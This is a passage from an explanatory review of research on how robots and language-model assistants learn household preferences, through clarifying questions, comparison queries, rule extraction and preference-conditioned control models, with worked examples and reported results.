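The model that never asked still satisfied more than a quarter of the preferences, presumably because some of them, such as making toast in a toaster, are what most people want. When the untrained model was free to ask, it mostly assumed what the user wanted, asking roughly two questions per task although five or six preferences applied.

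The model in the last row had the whole list of preferences and still violated about a third of those that applied. In one kind of failure, it fetched the butter and toasted the bread but didn't butter the toast, which is a mistake in carrying out the task rather than in understanding the preference.

Asking before every action came closest to matching the results of having the list, but it took 22 questions per breakfast. Many of those questions were unnecessary, such as whether the stove was on medium heat, which the model could have checked itself.

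### Learning to ask from a teacher that knows the answer

Reflection-DPO trains a model to ask better questions. It uses a *teacher*, whose prompt lists the user's preferences, and a *student*, whose prompt doesn't. Training works as follows:

1. The student attempts a task. At every step, the teacher chooses what it would do in the same situation.
2. Where their choices differ, the student sees both and writes a question that might have helped it to predict the teacher's action.
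3. The system calculates how much the question helps: gain = P(teacher's action | history and question) − P(teacher's action | history). Both probabilities come from the student.
4. If the gain is above a set minimum, the system keeps the question as the right thing to do at that step. If not, it keeps the teacher's action, unless the student finds that action far less likely than its own. In that case it discards the step.
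5. The student then trains on pairs of responses, which makes the question or action that the system kept more likely and the student's original choice less likely. This kind of training is called *direct preference optimization*, or DPO.

Suppose the teacher has access to the owner's preference for upside-down cups and turns the cup over, while the student stands it upright. The student gives the teacher's action a probability of 20% (all figures here are invented). The system keeps the question "Which way up do you keep your cups?" because adding it raises the probability to 45%, but rejects "Is the cupboard open?" because the probability stays at 20%. The formula adds the question but not the user's reply, so a leading question such as "Shall I turn the cup over?" might score well just because it mentions the right action.

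When Patel and colleagues left out the question-writing step and trained the student on the teacher's actions alone, it asked about one question per task and satisfied only 16.5% of preferences, well below the model that never asked. The teacher already knows the user's preferences and has no need to ask, so a student that copies it learns to act as if it knew them too. Its training examples show the teacher turning cups over for one owner and not for another, but nothing in the student's prompt explains the difference.

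With the questions included, the student satisfied 8.6 percentage points more preferences than the untrained model and 6.1 more than ReAct, the best of the methods Patel and colleagues count as rivals. It did almost as well for new users as for those in its training, which suggests that it learned a general skill rather than particular people's tastes. But at 5.5 preferences per breakfast, the 8.6-point gain is only about half a preference, and the student asked about seven more questions to get it. That is about fifteen extra questions for each extra preference satisfied.

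Nothing in the training discouraged questions, and Patel and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for them. They also suggest letting the assistant use what it learned from the same user in earlier interactions, since in this test it starts with no knowledge of any user.

Simulated users can't show whether real people would welcome the robot's questions. They answer immediately from a written list and don't mind being asked many questions. Real people may not know they have a preference until they are served a breakfast they don't want. The test does show that the model asks too little without training, and that training can change this.

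### Questions that separate rival rules

The assistants in ADAPT start with no evidence about the user. If the owner has shown the robot a few examples, it can work out which rules would fit them and ask about the differences. APRICOT, which took part in the PARSEC comparison without its questions, does this for groceries in a fridge. Wang, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *APRICOT*, describe the procedure:

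1. The owner gives two demonstrations. Language models write five different preferences that fit both of them, and each starts with a probability of 20%.
2. The system makes a plan for the new groceries under each preference. A language model then scores how well every plan would suit every preference, from 0 to 1.
3. For each plan, the system works out how far it falls short of the best plan under each preference, and averages these shortfalls using the preferences' probabilities. If any plan has an average of 0.07 or less, the robot uses it and stops asking.
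4. Otherwise, the robot picks from twenty yes-or-no questions, two for each pair of preferences. A language model pretends to be a user with each preference in turn and predicts the answers. The robot asks the question that should reduce entropy most, updates the probabilities and returns to step 3.

Take the owner from an earlier example, who stores a wine glass and a water glass upside down, and a coffee mug and a soup mug upright. The robot now has to put away an everyday glass teacup. At least five rules fit the examples:

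| Rule | Where it puts the teacup | "Do you keep glass teacups upside down?" | "Does it depend on the material or the drink?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass upside down, pottery upright | Upside down | Yes | Yes |
| Cold drinks upside down, hot food and drink upright | Upright | No | Yes |
| No handle upside down, handle upright | Upright | No | No |
| Tall upside down, short upright | Upright | No | No |
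| For guests upside down, for every day upright | Upright | No | No |

Standing the teacup upright is wrong under one rule in five, an average shortfall of 0.2, so the robot asks. With five equally likely rules, the entropy is 2.32 bits. If the answers are reliable, the question about teacups leaves one rule a fifth of the time and four rules otherwise, so the expected entropy afterwards is

0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 bits

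The question about material and drink leaves two rules or three:

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1.58 = 1.35 bits

The robot therefore asks about material and drink. If the owner says no, the teacup goes upright under all three remaining rules, so the robot can stop. If the owner says yes, it has to ask a second question. Asking about the teacup would have settled how to place it immediately, but would probably have left four possible rules for other cups. APRICOT chooses its questions to learn the owner's rule, but decides when to stop asking based only on the current task.

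Wang and colleagues tested the method on 100 invented cases, with a language model simulating the user. The question counts marked "about" follow from the percentage savings they report.

| Method | Right preference found | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the examples and never ask, as TidyBot does | 35% | 0 |
| Let a language model run the whole conversation | 39% | About 7.7 |
| Let a language model question the user about the same five candidates | 43% | About 4.0 |
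| APRICOT | 58% | 2.15 |

In one of these conversations, a rival method asked a sensible question, misread the answer "no" and chose the wrong candidate. APRICOT is less prone to this error because it updates the probabilities with a formula instead of relying on the language model's impression of the conversation. It still depends on the model to predict what each kind of user would say. Wrong predictions caused 6 of its 42 failures, and in another 9 the simulated user gave a wrong answer. In 8 cases, the system and the user disagreed about categories, such as whether a tomato is a fruit. For the more complicated preferences, asking more questions eventually lowered accuracy, since each answer was another chance for a mistake.

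In 11 of the failures, none of the five candidate rules was right, and a yes-or-no question can't reveal that. If all five rules concern which way up the cups go, an owner who hangs them on hooks has no way to say so. In *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) let the user reply freely. Their system also adds one more candidate, a person with no stated goal. If that person would be more likely to say "they go on the hooks" than anyone else on the list, the system writes new candidates. Their trials also used language models as users, in a grocery-shopping task and a simulated home.

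### Turning a conversation into rules

APRICOT works out a preference for one job. Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, want the robot to reuse what it learns from a brief conversation with its owner. Their system, CLIPR, starts with about ten sample requests and the possible responses, with none marked as correct. A language model looks for differences between the responses that the owner hasn't yet mentioned, such as hot or cold, and asks about them. It then turns the answers into a numbered list of rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold."

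CLIPR tracks how often its decisions suit the owner. When its accuracy falls unusually far below its average, it may ask another question and propose revised rules. It adopts them only if they do at least as well as the old rules on decisions the owner has already judged.

Hyk and Saisubramanian tested CLIPR on three sets of household choices, with a language model as the user. The table gives average accuracy across four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

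| Test | CLIPR | Best other method | TidyBot | No information about the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous kitchen instructions, from AmbiK | 83.3% | 82.8% | 75.3% | 50.3% |
| Places for objects, from Housekeep | 47.8% | 44.4% | 35.5% | 28.0% |
| Fetching drinks and snacks | 67.1% | 60.3% | 31.0% | 30.8% |

On the kitchen instructions, the closest rival was given the right answers to its sample requests, while CLIPR had to learn them by asking. In the fetching test, the user ranks items strictly, for example Coke above Pepsi above Sprite. TidyBot's summary was hardly better than knowing nothing, perhaps because the eleven examples it summarized leave much of the ranking unknown. CLIPR's leads on the first two tests are small compared with how much its accuracy varied between models.

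The Housekeep result reflects general knowledge more than personal taste. Hyk and Saisubramanian built this user's preferences from the places that Housekeep's annotators accepted most often, so a robot with a perfect general prior could have matched them without a conversation. The models scored only 28%, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight places offered. The scoring was strict, because annotators had also accepted up to four of the other places. Even so, much of what CLIPR learned by asking in this test was where most people put things.

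Rules written by one model often worked when another model used them, though not for every pair of models, so an owner might not have to start again after a software update. When a simulated user deliberately gave misleading answers, CLIPR adopted 8 of the 33 proposed revisions. Checking revisions against earlier decisions raised accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points compared with adopting them all.

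Thirty people aged 18 to 30 then tried CLIPR and two other methods, GATE and CIPHER, on 55 kitchen decisions. GATE also asks questions, but it keeps the transcript instead of writing rules. CIPHER learns from a correction after each decision.

| Decisions | CLIPR | GATE | CIPHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the sample requests | 84.0% | 69.5% | 61.4% |
| New objects or situations | 87.3% | 85.3% | 80.5% |

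All but one of the participants agreed that the rules represented their preferences accurately, and participants found that CLIPR took less effort than CIPHER. CLIPR's lead over GATE was statistically significant only for the familiar kind of decision. With a simulated user, GATE had scored higher on those decisions, at 100% against 94.6% for CLIPR. GATE could ask up to fifteen questions in that simulation and only five in the study with people, so the switch to real users may not be the only cause of the reversal. The reversal is still a good reason not to rank methods by simulated conversations.

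A model may also fail to follow a written rule. In a sample from the paper, the rules forbid caffeine after lunch, and at 3 p.m. the model has to choose between hot coffee, iced tea and cola. It serves the iced tea, calling it "non-caffeinated style". All three drinks normally contain caffeine, so the model should have asked.

CLIPR assumes that preferences stay the same and that the owner accepts or corrects every decision, so it doesn't cover owners who turn the cups back over without telling the robot.

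### Asking while the owner is holding the cup

Some facts are hard to cover in a conversation about sample requests. The robot may need to know who a particular cup belongs to, what that person drinks from it and where it is kept. Owners rarely think to explain such things, and they don't know which of these facts the robot lacks.

Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *EgoAsk*, have the owner wear smart glasses that share their view with the robot. When the owner handles a cup, the system looks up the chores in which the robot might later use it, such as fetching a drink or putting it away. A language model lists personal facts that could affect those chores. For each fact, it imagines two possible answers and explains how each would change what the robot does, which is a rough version of the rule that an answer has value only if it could change an action. The system then removes anything it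 already knows and scores the rest:

value = relevance to what the owner is doing × usefulness to the robot

Both scores run from 0 to 2. Their product is the question's value, and the robot postpones any question with a value of 0. If the owner is drinking from the cup, "What do you usually drink from this cup?" might score 2 × 2 = 4, while a question about the cup's shelf scores 0 × 2 = 0. When the owner puts the cup in a cupboard, the shelf question scores 4 and the drink question scores 0.

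Eighteen people tested the system in a laboratory arranged as a home. In each of three rounds, they put away five everyday objects. In one round they chose what to teach the robot, in another they answered its questions after tidying, and in the third they answered its questions while tidying. They rated how much trouble each round was, from 1 (least) to 7 (most).

| Source of trouble | User chooses what to teach | Robot asks afterwards | Robot asks during the task |
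|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of what the robot still needs to know | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Having to recall how they handled the object | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |

Because the robot asked questions, people didn't have to decide what to teach it. One participant described how they used things and where they kept them as facts "I basically wouldn't say on my own." When the robot asked during the task, participants also didn't have to recall what they had done. Asking then may have interrupted them more, but the overall difference in interruption wasn't significant, and neither was the difference in workload. Eleven of the eighteen participants preferred questions during the task, five preferred them afterwards, and two preferred to choose what to teach.

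The study by Hu and colleagues is evidence about what people will tolerate from a robot in a single session. It didn't measure whether the robot learned the right facts, or have it use them in a later chore. Participants also had to imagine owning the objects, which the experimenters supplied.

### How widely an answer applies

After the owner answers, the robot must decide which other objects the answer covers. Suppose a kitchen has twelve cups. Nine belong to the owner, who keeps them upside down, and three belong to a flatmate, who keeps them upright. The robot asks the owner about one of the nine, hears "upside down", and then puts away the other eleven, asking again whenever no stored rule covers a cup.

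| What the robot stores | Further questions | Cups the wrong way up |
|---|---|---|
| This cup goes upside down | 11 | 0 |
| The owner's cups go upside down | 1, to the flatmate | 0 |
| All cups go upside down | 0 | 3 |

The robot will repeat its question if the rule is too narrow, and will apply the owner's habit to the flatmate if the rule is too broad. The middle rule works best, but only if the robot knows who each cup belongs to, which is the kind of fact EgoAsk collects.

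Language models can easily store a rule that is broader than the user's answer. In one conversation from Hyk and Saisubramanian's study, the system asks how the user likes a drink with a meal, and the user says cold, always. The system stores this as "Always serve drinks cold", which leaves out the meal. A robot following that rule would also serve the user's bedtime tea cold. CLIPR's check against earlier decisions would catch the error only if the user had already judged a request for a hot drink.

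EgoAsk tries to preserve the limits a user puts on an answer. If a user says "I only use this cup for water", it records the user, the particular cup, the water and the word "only". This guards against applying the answer too broadly, but facts tied to one cup may be lost when the cup breaks, and the robot will then ask the same questions about its replacement.

The robot can also ask the owner how broadly an answer applies. Hu and colleagues recommend that the robot check whether the answer describes a single occasion or a lasting habit, and repeat back what it has stored. One of their participants, told only that the robot had remembered, wondered, "What did you remember?" A reply such as "I'll keep all your cups upside down, but not your flatmate's" would let the owner correct the rule before the robot uses it. If the scope is still unclear, the robot can ask, "All your cups, or just this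 one?" This adds one question but could make ten later ones unnecessary.

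## Preferences about how an object is moved and set down

Once the robot knows which shelf a cup belongs on and which way up it goes, it still has to decide how to carry it there. If the cup is full of coffee and there is a laptop on the table, the owner may care more about how the robot moves the cup than where it ends up. The robot has to choose how fast to move, how far to tilt the cup, how high to lift it above the table, how much room to leave around the laptop and how firmly to grip. These choices are matters of degree, which makes them harder to put into words than the choice of a shelf.

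### Why words are less precise here

An instruction to move an object "slowly" is less precise than one to put it on "the top shelf", because "slowly" covers a wide range of speeds. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) points out that people interpret words like "slow" differently, which is one reason researchers began showing people two behaviours and asking which was better.

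The same problem weakens the robot's general prior. People often write that hot drinks need care, but they seldom record how many centimetres they leave between a cup and a laptop, so a language model's training data probably contains very little about it. Miura's tests are consistent with this, since the models predicted which furniture a room contains better than where it stands. The robot can probably learn from a language model to keep coffee away from a laptop, but not whether this owner would accept 10 cm or want 40.

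Owners may not know how they want a cup moved until they see the robot carry it, and even those who do know will probably describe it loosely. In *TacStyle* (Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues, 2026), a language model described how a robot arm wiped a table at five different heights, where a lower arm presses harder. It used "firm" for the two lowest heights and "softly" for the two highest, so "wipe firmly" could mean at least two different pressures. People would probably be no more exact than the model.

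### Scoring a movement

To compare movements by degree, researchers often use a *reward function*, a formula that scores behaviours by how well they suit the user. The simplest kind is a weighted sum of *features*, which are measurable aspects of the movement. With two features, it might be

R = w₁ × clearance + w₂ × speed

Clearance is how far the cup stays from the laptop, speed is how quickly it arrives, and both range from 0 to 1. The weights w₁ and w₂ represent this user's preferences, which the robot has to learn.

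Suppose the robot shows the owner two routes and asks which is better, a *comparison query*. Route A goes around the laptop, with a clearance of 0.9 and a speed of 0.3. Route B goes close by it, with a clearance of 0.3 and a speed of 0.8. People don't always pick the option that suits them best, especially when the two are close, so researchers usually assume a noisy choice, known as the *Boltzmann* model:

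P(user picks A) = exp(β × R(A)) / [exp(β × R(A)) + exp(β × R(B))]

The larger β is, the more consistently the user picks the route with the higher score. If β is 0, the user picks at random. The table uses β = 5 and three possible sets of weights, to which the robot initially assigns equal probability. All figures are invented.

| Weights (clearance, speed) | R(A) | R(B) | P(user picks A) | Probability before | Probability after the user picks A |
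|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 87% | 33% | 53% |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 56% | 33% | 34% |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 20% | 33% | 12% |

To get the last column, the robot multiplies each starting probability by the chance that such a user would pick A, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 100%. Its average estimate of the weights moves from 0.50 and 0.50 to 0.62 and 0.38.

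The owner never had to say how much speed they would give up for more distance from the laptop. But one answer brings the estimate only partway to the owner's preference, and some pairs of routes barely change it. If one route were both faster and farther from the laptop, users of all three kinds would usually pick it, so the robot would learn little from the choice.

A weighted sum also assumes that each feature matters in the same way regardless of the others' values. Shankar and colleagues give the counterexample of someone who prefers a fast robot to a slow one and a silent robot to a talkative one, yet dislikes a robot that is both fast and silent because it startles them. No pair of weights can represent that preference, so the designer would have to add a separate feature for the combination.

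### Asking before a push

In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) had a robot make comparison queries while it worked. The robot had to push a yellow cup to a spot that only the user knew. At each step, it could ask which of two pushes was better, so the questions were about movements, although the preference was about the cup's destination.

In Myers and colleagues' method, the robot decides whether to ask the user a question by estimating how much the answer should improve the score of its next push. It calculates this value of information for many pairs of pushes and asks about the pair with the highest value if that value exceeds a chosen threshold. Otherwise it pushes the cup according to its current estimate.

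Suppose the cup might belong on the left (60%) or on the right (40%), and a push in the correct direction scores 1. Pushing left now has an expected score of 0.6. If the user's answers are right 90% of the time, following the answer has an expected score of 0.9, so the question is worth 0.3. With a threshold of 0.1, the robot asks. But if both spots are still straight ahead, the next push is the same for either one, and the question is worth nothing until the paths divide. (The equation in the paper picks the best push separately for each possible destination before averaging. Taken literally, that makes every question worth zero, so the calculation here follows the paper's description in words.)

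In simulation, the method moved objects closer to what the user wanted, with fewer questions, than asking at random or asking whenever the robot was uncertain. Myers and colleagues then had a real robot arm push the yellow cup to a square of blue tape. A program answered the robot's questions, and they used only starting positions from which the method had succeeded in simulation. The test therefore showed that the movements could transfer to a real arm, but it didn't measure how often they would work.

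Real people took part only in a driving simulation, where 22 participants chose between actions such as slowing down and changing lanes. The method asked an average of 8.2 questions, and the car's average speed was within 8% of what the person wanted. The version that asked when uncertain averaged 10.3 questions and missed the preferred speed by 15%. On average, 8.5 of its questions repeated the one it had just asked, because it couldn't tell that the answer wouldn't help.

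The study is good early evidence for judging a question by its effect on the robot's next movement. But the robot needs training in advance for a range of possible goals, and its user must answer immediately. Myers and colleagues also acknowledge that people may find two arm movements hard to compare, and suggest showing the movements in a simulator first.

### Asking about what the demonstrations missed

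An owner could instead show the robot how to carry the coffee by guiding its arm. But someone concentrating on keeping the cup well away from the laptop may pay little attention to how close it comes to a person at the table. The robot may then infer that distance from people doesn't matter, or even that the owner likes the cup to pass close to people.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, try to correct this before the robot asks anything. Their method has four steps:

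1. The robot sorts the features into three groups: those the demonstrations taught well, those they covered poorly, and those that have nothing to do with the task. It identifies the poorly covered ones from how much they vary in the demonstrations.
2. It keeps its estimated weights for the well-taught features. It discards its estimates for the poorly covered ones and starts again with no opinion. It sets the irrelevant ones close to zero.
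3. It picks the comparison that should reduce its uncertainty most. Because the uncertainty is now mostly about the poorly covered features, the two movements tend to differ in those.
4. It tells the user what it is unsure about, for example the distance to the person, and asks them to focus on that when they choose.

The robot uses general common sense to decide which features are irrelevant. For every feature, the system asks GPT-5.2 ten times whether a typical person would consider it necessary for the task. In the coffee task, the relevant features are tilt, height above the table, distance from the laptop and distance from the person. The distances to an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker pen are irrelevant. The language model judges only whether a feature matters, and the weights come from the user. That division seems sensible, because language models have little text about exact distances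 to learn from.

The method could still fail an owner with unusual preferences. Most people wouldn't care whether coffee is kept away from their drawing pens, and the prompt tells the model to leave a feature out when in doubt. Ordinary comparisons could gradually correct the omission, because the robot sets the feature's weight near zero rather than exactly at zero. But when the robot names a feature to focus on, it assumes that the owner's answer reflects only that feature. If the owner picks a route because it avoids the pens, the robot will attribute the choice to the other feature it named.

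Merker and colleagues tested the method in simulation on the coffee task and on carrying a utensil past a stove. They scored each robot by how well its preferred movements matched the simulated user's true weights. Compared with standard comparison queries, which start from the uncorrected demonstrations, the new starting weights improved the score by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove task, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them. Because the benefit comes early, the method suits owners who won't answer many questions.

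If the robot wrongly classes a well-taught feature as poorly covered, it discards what the owner taught it and has to ask questions to relearn it.

Twelve people then answered ten comparisons per task, with and without the corrected starting weights and with and without the explanation. Both changes significantly improved what the robot learned, and they worked best together. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and cut the reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale.

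Merker and colleagues told these participants the four goals, such as keeping the mug upright and away from the laptop, so the participants weren't expressing their own preferences. The researchers also simulated the faulty demonstrations and gave the robot the correct diagnosis of what those had missed. The study shows that people can convey a known goal more efficiently this way, but owners who are still working out what they want may find it harder.

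Focusing on one feature also has a drawback. In simulations with one neglected feature, robots that gave explanations did best after a few questions and then got worse, because the answers didn't show how to balance that feature against the others. One participant likewise wasn't sure "how much to prioritize" the named feature. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the user's attention as the robot learns, but haven't tested when to do so.

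### When comparisons are too tiring

Comparisons take less physical effort than guiding a robot's arm, but a long series of them can still exhaust people. Shankar and colleagues studied this with ten adults who had partial or complete paralysis. The participants watched videos of a robot fetching things in a kitchen and gave their preferences for how fast it moved, how close it came and how often it announced what it was doing.

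Participants expressed their preferences in three ways. A questionnaire took about four minutes. Speaking or typing freely took a little over six, with responses ranging from 4 to 226 words. The comparisons would have required up to 153 choices, and participants had completed only about 41 when the researchers stopped them after half an hour. Speaking or typing freely was less demanding than the comparisons on every measure of workload. It was also less mentally and physically demanding than the questionnaire, but scored slightly worse for effort and frustration. Shankar and colleagues attribute the worse scores to one participant who was already worn out from the comparisons.

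The comparison method in this study was unusually demanding because participants had to compare every pair instead of only the informative ones. At their pace of about 44 seconds per comparison, the ten comparisons that Merker and colleagues used would take a little over seven minutes, not much longer than free speech. Shankar and colleagues argue that even well-chosen comparisons are too demanding for people with severe impairments. They may be right, but they didn't test this.

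A language model uses each person's comments and health information to write a default behaviour, exceptions and reasons. For example, the robot might normally keep a medium distance, but a larger one when approaching from the side, because the user felt uncomfortable there. The system converts these into yes-or-no rules, repeats the process ten times, and has a second language model pick the version with the fewest logical faults.

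Participants and three occupational therapists rated the resulting rules highly, but they didn't rate a robot following them. Shankar and colleagues also didn't compare the rules with the output of the other two methods. The rules use coarse settings such as low, medium and high. The therapists noted that the system didn't use a person's diagnosis to adjust the robot before the person had commented. They wanted a better general prior for people with that condition.

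Speech probably worked here partly because people had just watched the robot. "Too fast" is easier to interpret when it clearly refers to the speed the robot just used.

### Giving the request to the control model

A simpler approach would be to pass the owner's words directly to the program that moves the arm. *LIBERO-PeRM*, the simulated test mentioned earlier, measures how well that works. It divides preferences into three kinds, which its creators illustrate with putting a mug on a table:

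- *Motion* preferences concern the path, such as keeping the mug away from part of the table.
- *Skill* preferences concern how the robot carries out a step, such as setting the mug down with its handle facing outward.
- *User-profile* preferences affect which object or place the robot chooses. For someone who likes to protect their tables, it should use a coaster.

The table shows how six control models performed without training on these preferences. "Done" is the percentage of tasks completed. "Score" measures how well the robot followed the preference. Each completed task scores 0, 25, 75 or 100%, and each failed task scores 0.

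| Control model | No preference, done | Motion, done | Motion, score | Skill, done | Skill, score | User profile, done and score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.6 | 97.5 | 24.4 | 100.0 | 25.0 | 19.1 |
| π0-fast | 86.9 | 80.0 | 27.6 | 73.1 | 18.3 | 17.7 |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 88.3 | 90.0 | 20.7 | 76.9 | 11.5 | 9.8 |
| UniVLA | 80.8 | 90.0 | 10.2 | 71.8 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 91.2 | 70.0 | 7.3 | 64.1 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
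| SmolVLA | 60.0 | 16.7 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The best model, π0.5 from Physical Intelligence, completed nearly every motion and skill task while mostly ignoring the preference. Its scores are a quarter of its completion rates, as they would be if every completed task earned the lowest mark above zero. An owner who saw the mug arrive on the table might not realise that the robot had ignored their preference. User-profile preferences were the hardest, because a robot that picks the wrong object or place also fails the task.

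Further training on demonstrations helped π0.5 a great deal, but the kind of training mattered:

| Training | Motion, score | Skill, score | User profile, score | No preference, done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 85.4 | 76.7 | 85.2 | Not reported |
| Preferences only, tested in a new layout | 43.4 | 26.9 | 20.6 | Not reported |
| Ordinary tasks first, then preferences | 67.4 | 72.1 | 81.0 | 52.3 |
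| Ordinary tasks and preferences mixed | 66.1 | 89.3 | 91.3 | 91.0 |

Much of what the robot had learned no longer worked when the objects were rearranged. Teaching it preferences after ordinary tasks also made it worse at tasks that came with no preference, and it completed only about half of them. Mixing the two in training avoided this, but the robot then did worse on motion preferences, mainly because it failed to finish the tasks that included them.

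Mixed training also helped when the request only hinted at a preference. In one example, the instruction mentions that a mug has just come out of the microwave and is too hot to touch, so the robot should hold it by the handle. On such requests, the score was 70% with mixed training and 43% with training on preferences only. Words should work well in these cases because the reason is common knowledge and a handle is easy to name.

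The eight motion preferences are less specific than an owner might want. They include "speed up", "slow down" and "move higher", so the test can show that a robot went faster than usual, but not that it went as fast as its owner likes. Owners also combine requests, and when π0.5 had learned two preferences separately, it followed both together only 25% of the time. When a preference conflicted with the task, the model followed the task in 33% of attempts, the preference in 29% and neither in the rest. The test doesn't cover whether a robot should ask the user in such a case.

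### How much is "a bit more"?

Robledo and colleagues keep the spoken request but don't give it to the control model. Their system, TacStyle, first learns from demonstrations to describe each movement by a single number, *z*, on a scale such as gentle to firm. Training spaces the numbers so that

difference in z ≈ k × difference between the movements

where k is a constant. Two wipes that feel nearly the same get similar numbers, and a wipe halfway between gentle and firm should fall near the middle. A language model then sees a description of each end of the scale, the current value and the owner's request, and picks a new value. The control model moves the arm accordingly.

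Suppose the scale runs from 0 (gentlest) to 1 (firmest) and the robot wiped at 0.30. If the owner says "a bit firmer", the language model should choose a value between 0.40 and 0.50, because its instructions define a slight change as 10% to 20% of the range. For "much firmer", the change is 30% to 40%, which gives 0.60 to 0.70.

Robledo and colleagues tested TacStyle on wiping a table in simulation and on folding a T-shirt with a real arm, where the scale ran from loose to tight. They compared it with control models that received the words directly. Those models came about as close to the requested style as TacStyle when their training data included descriptions of every style, but they did much worse when it included descriptions of only the two extremes, which is all TacStyle needs. TacStyle's advantage is therefore mostly that it requires less labelling.

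TacStyle was clearly better at successive adjustments than the models that received the words directly. Starting from the tightest fold, the researchers asked for "a bit more loosely than before" five times, and TacStyle's folds became steadily looser. The other models soon settled on one tightness, which was much the same whether the request was for looser or tighter folds.

The requests came from a language model, and no real users took part. TacStyle also learns one scale at a time, so it can't yet handle a request like "firmly but slowly". In principle, a designer could use the same approach for how firmly the robot grips a paper cup, if the demonstrations include a range of grips.

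The instruction that "a bit" means 10% to 20% is a general prior because it applies to every user, but some owners will mean less and others more. If an owner regularly has to say "a bit firmer" three times in a row, the robot could learn to take larger steps for that person, which would be easier than agreeing on a number.
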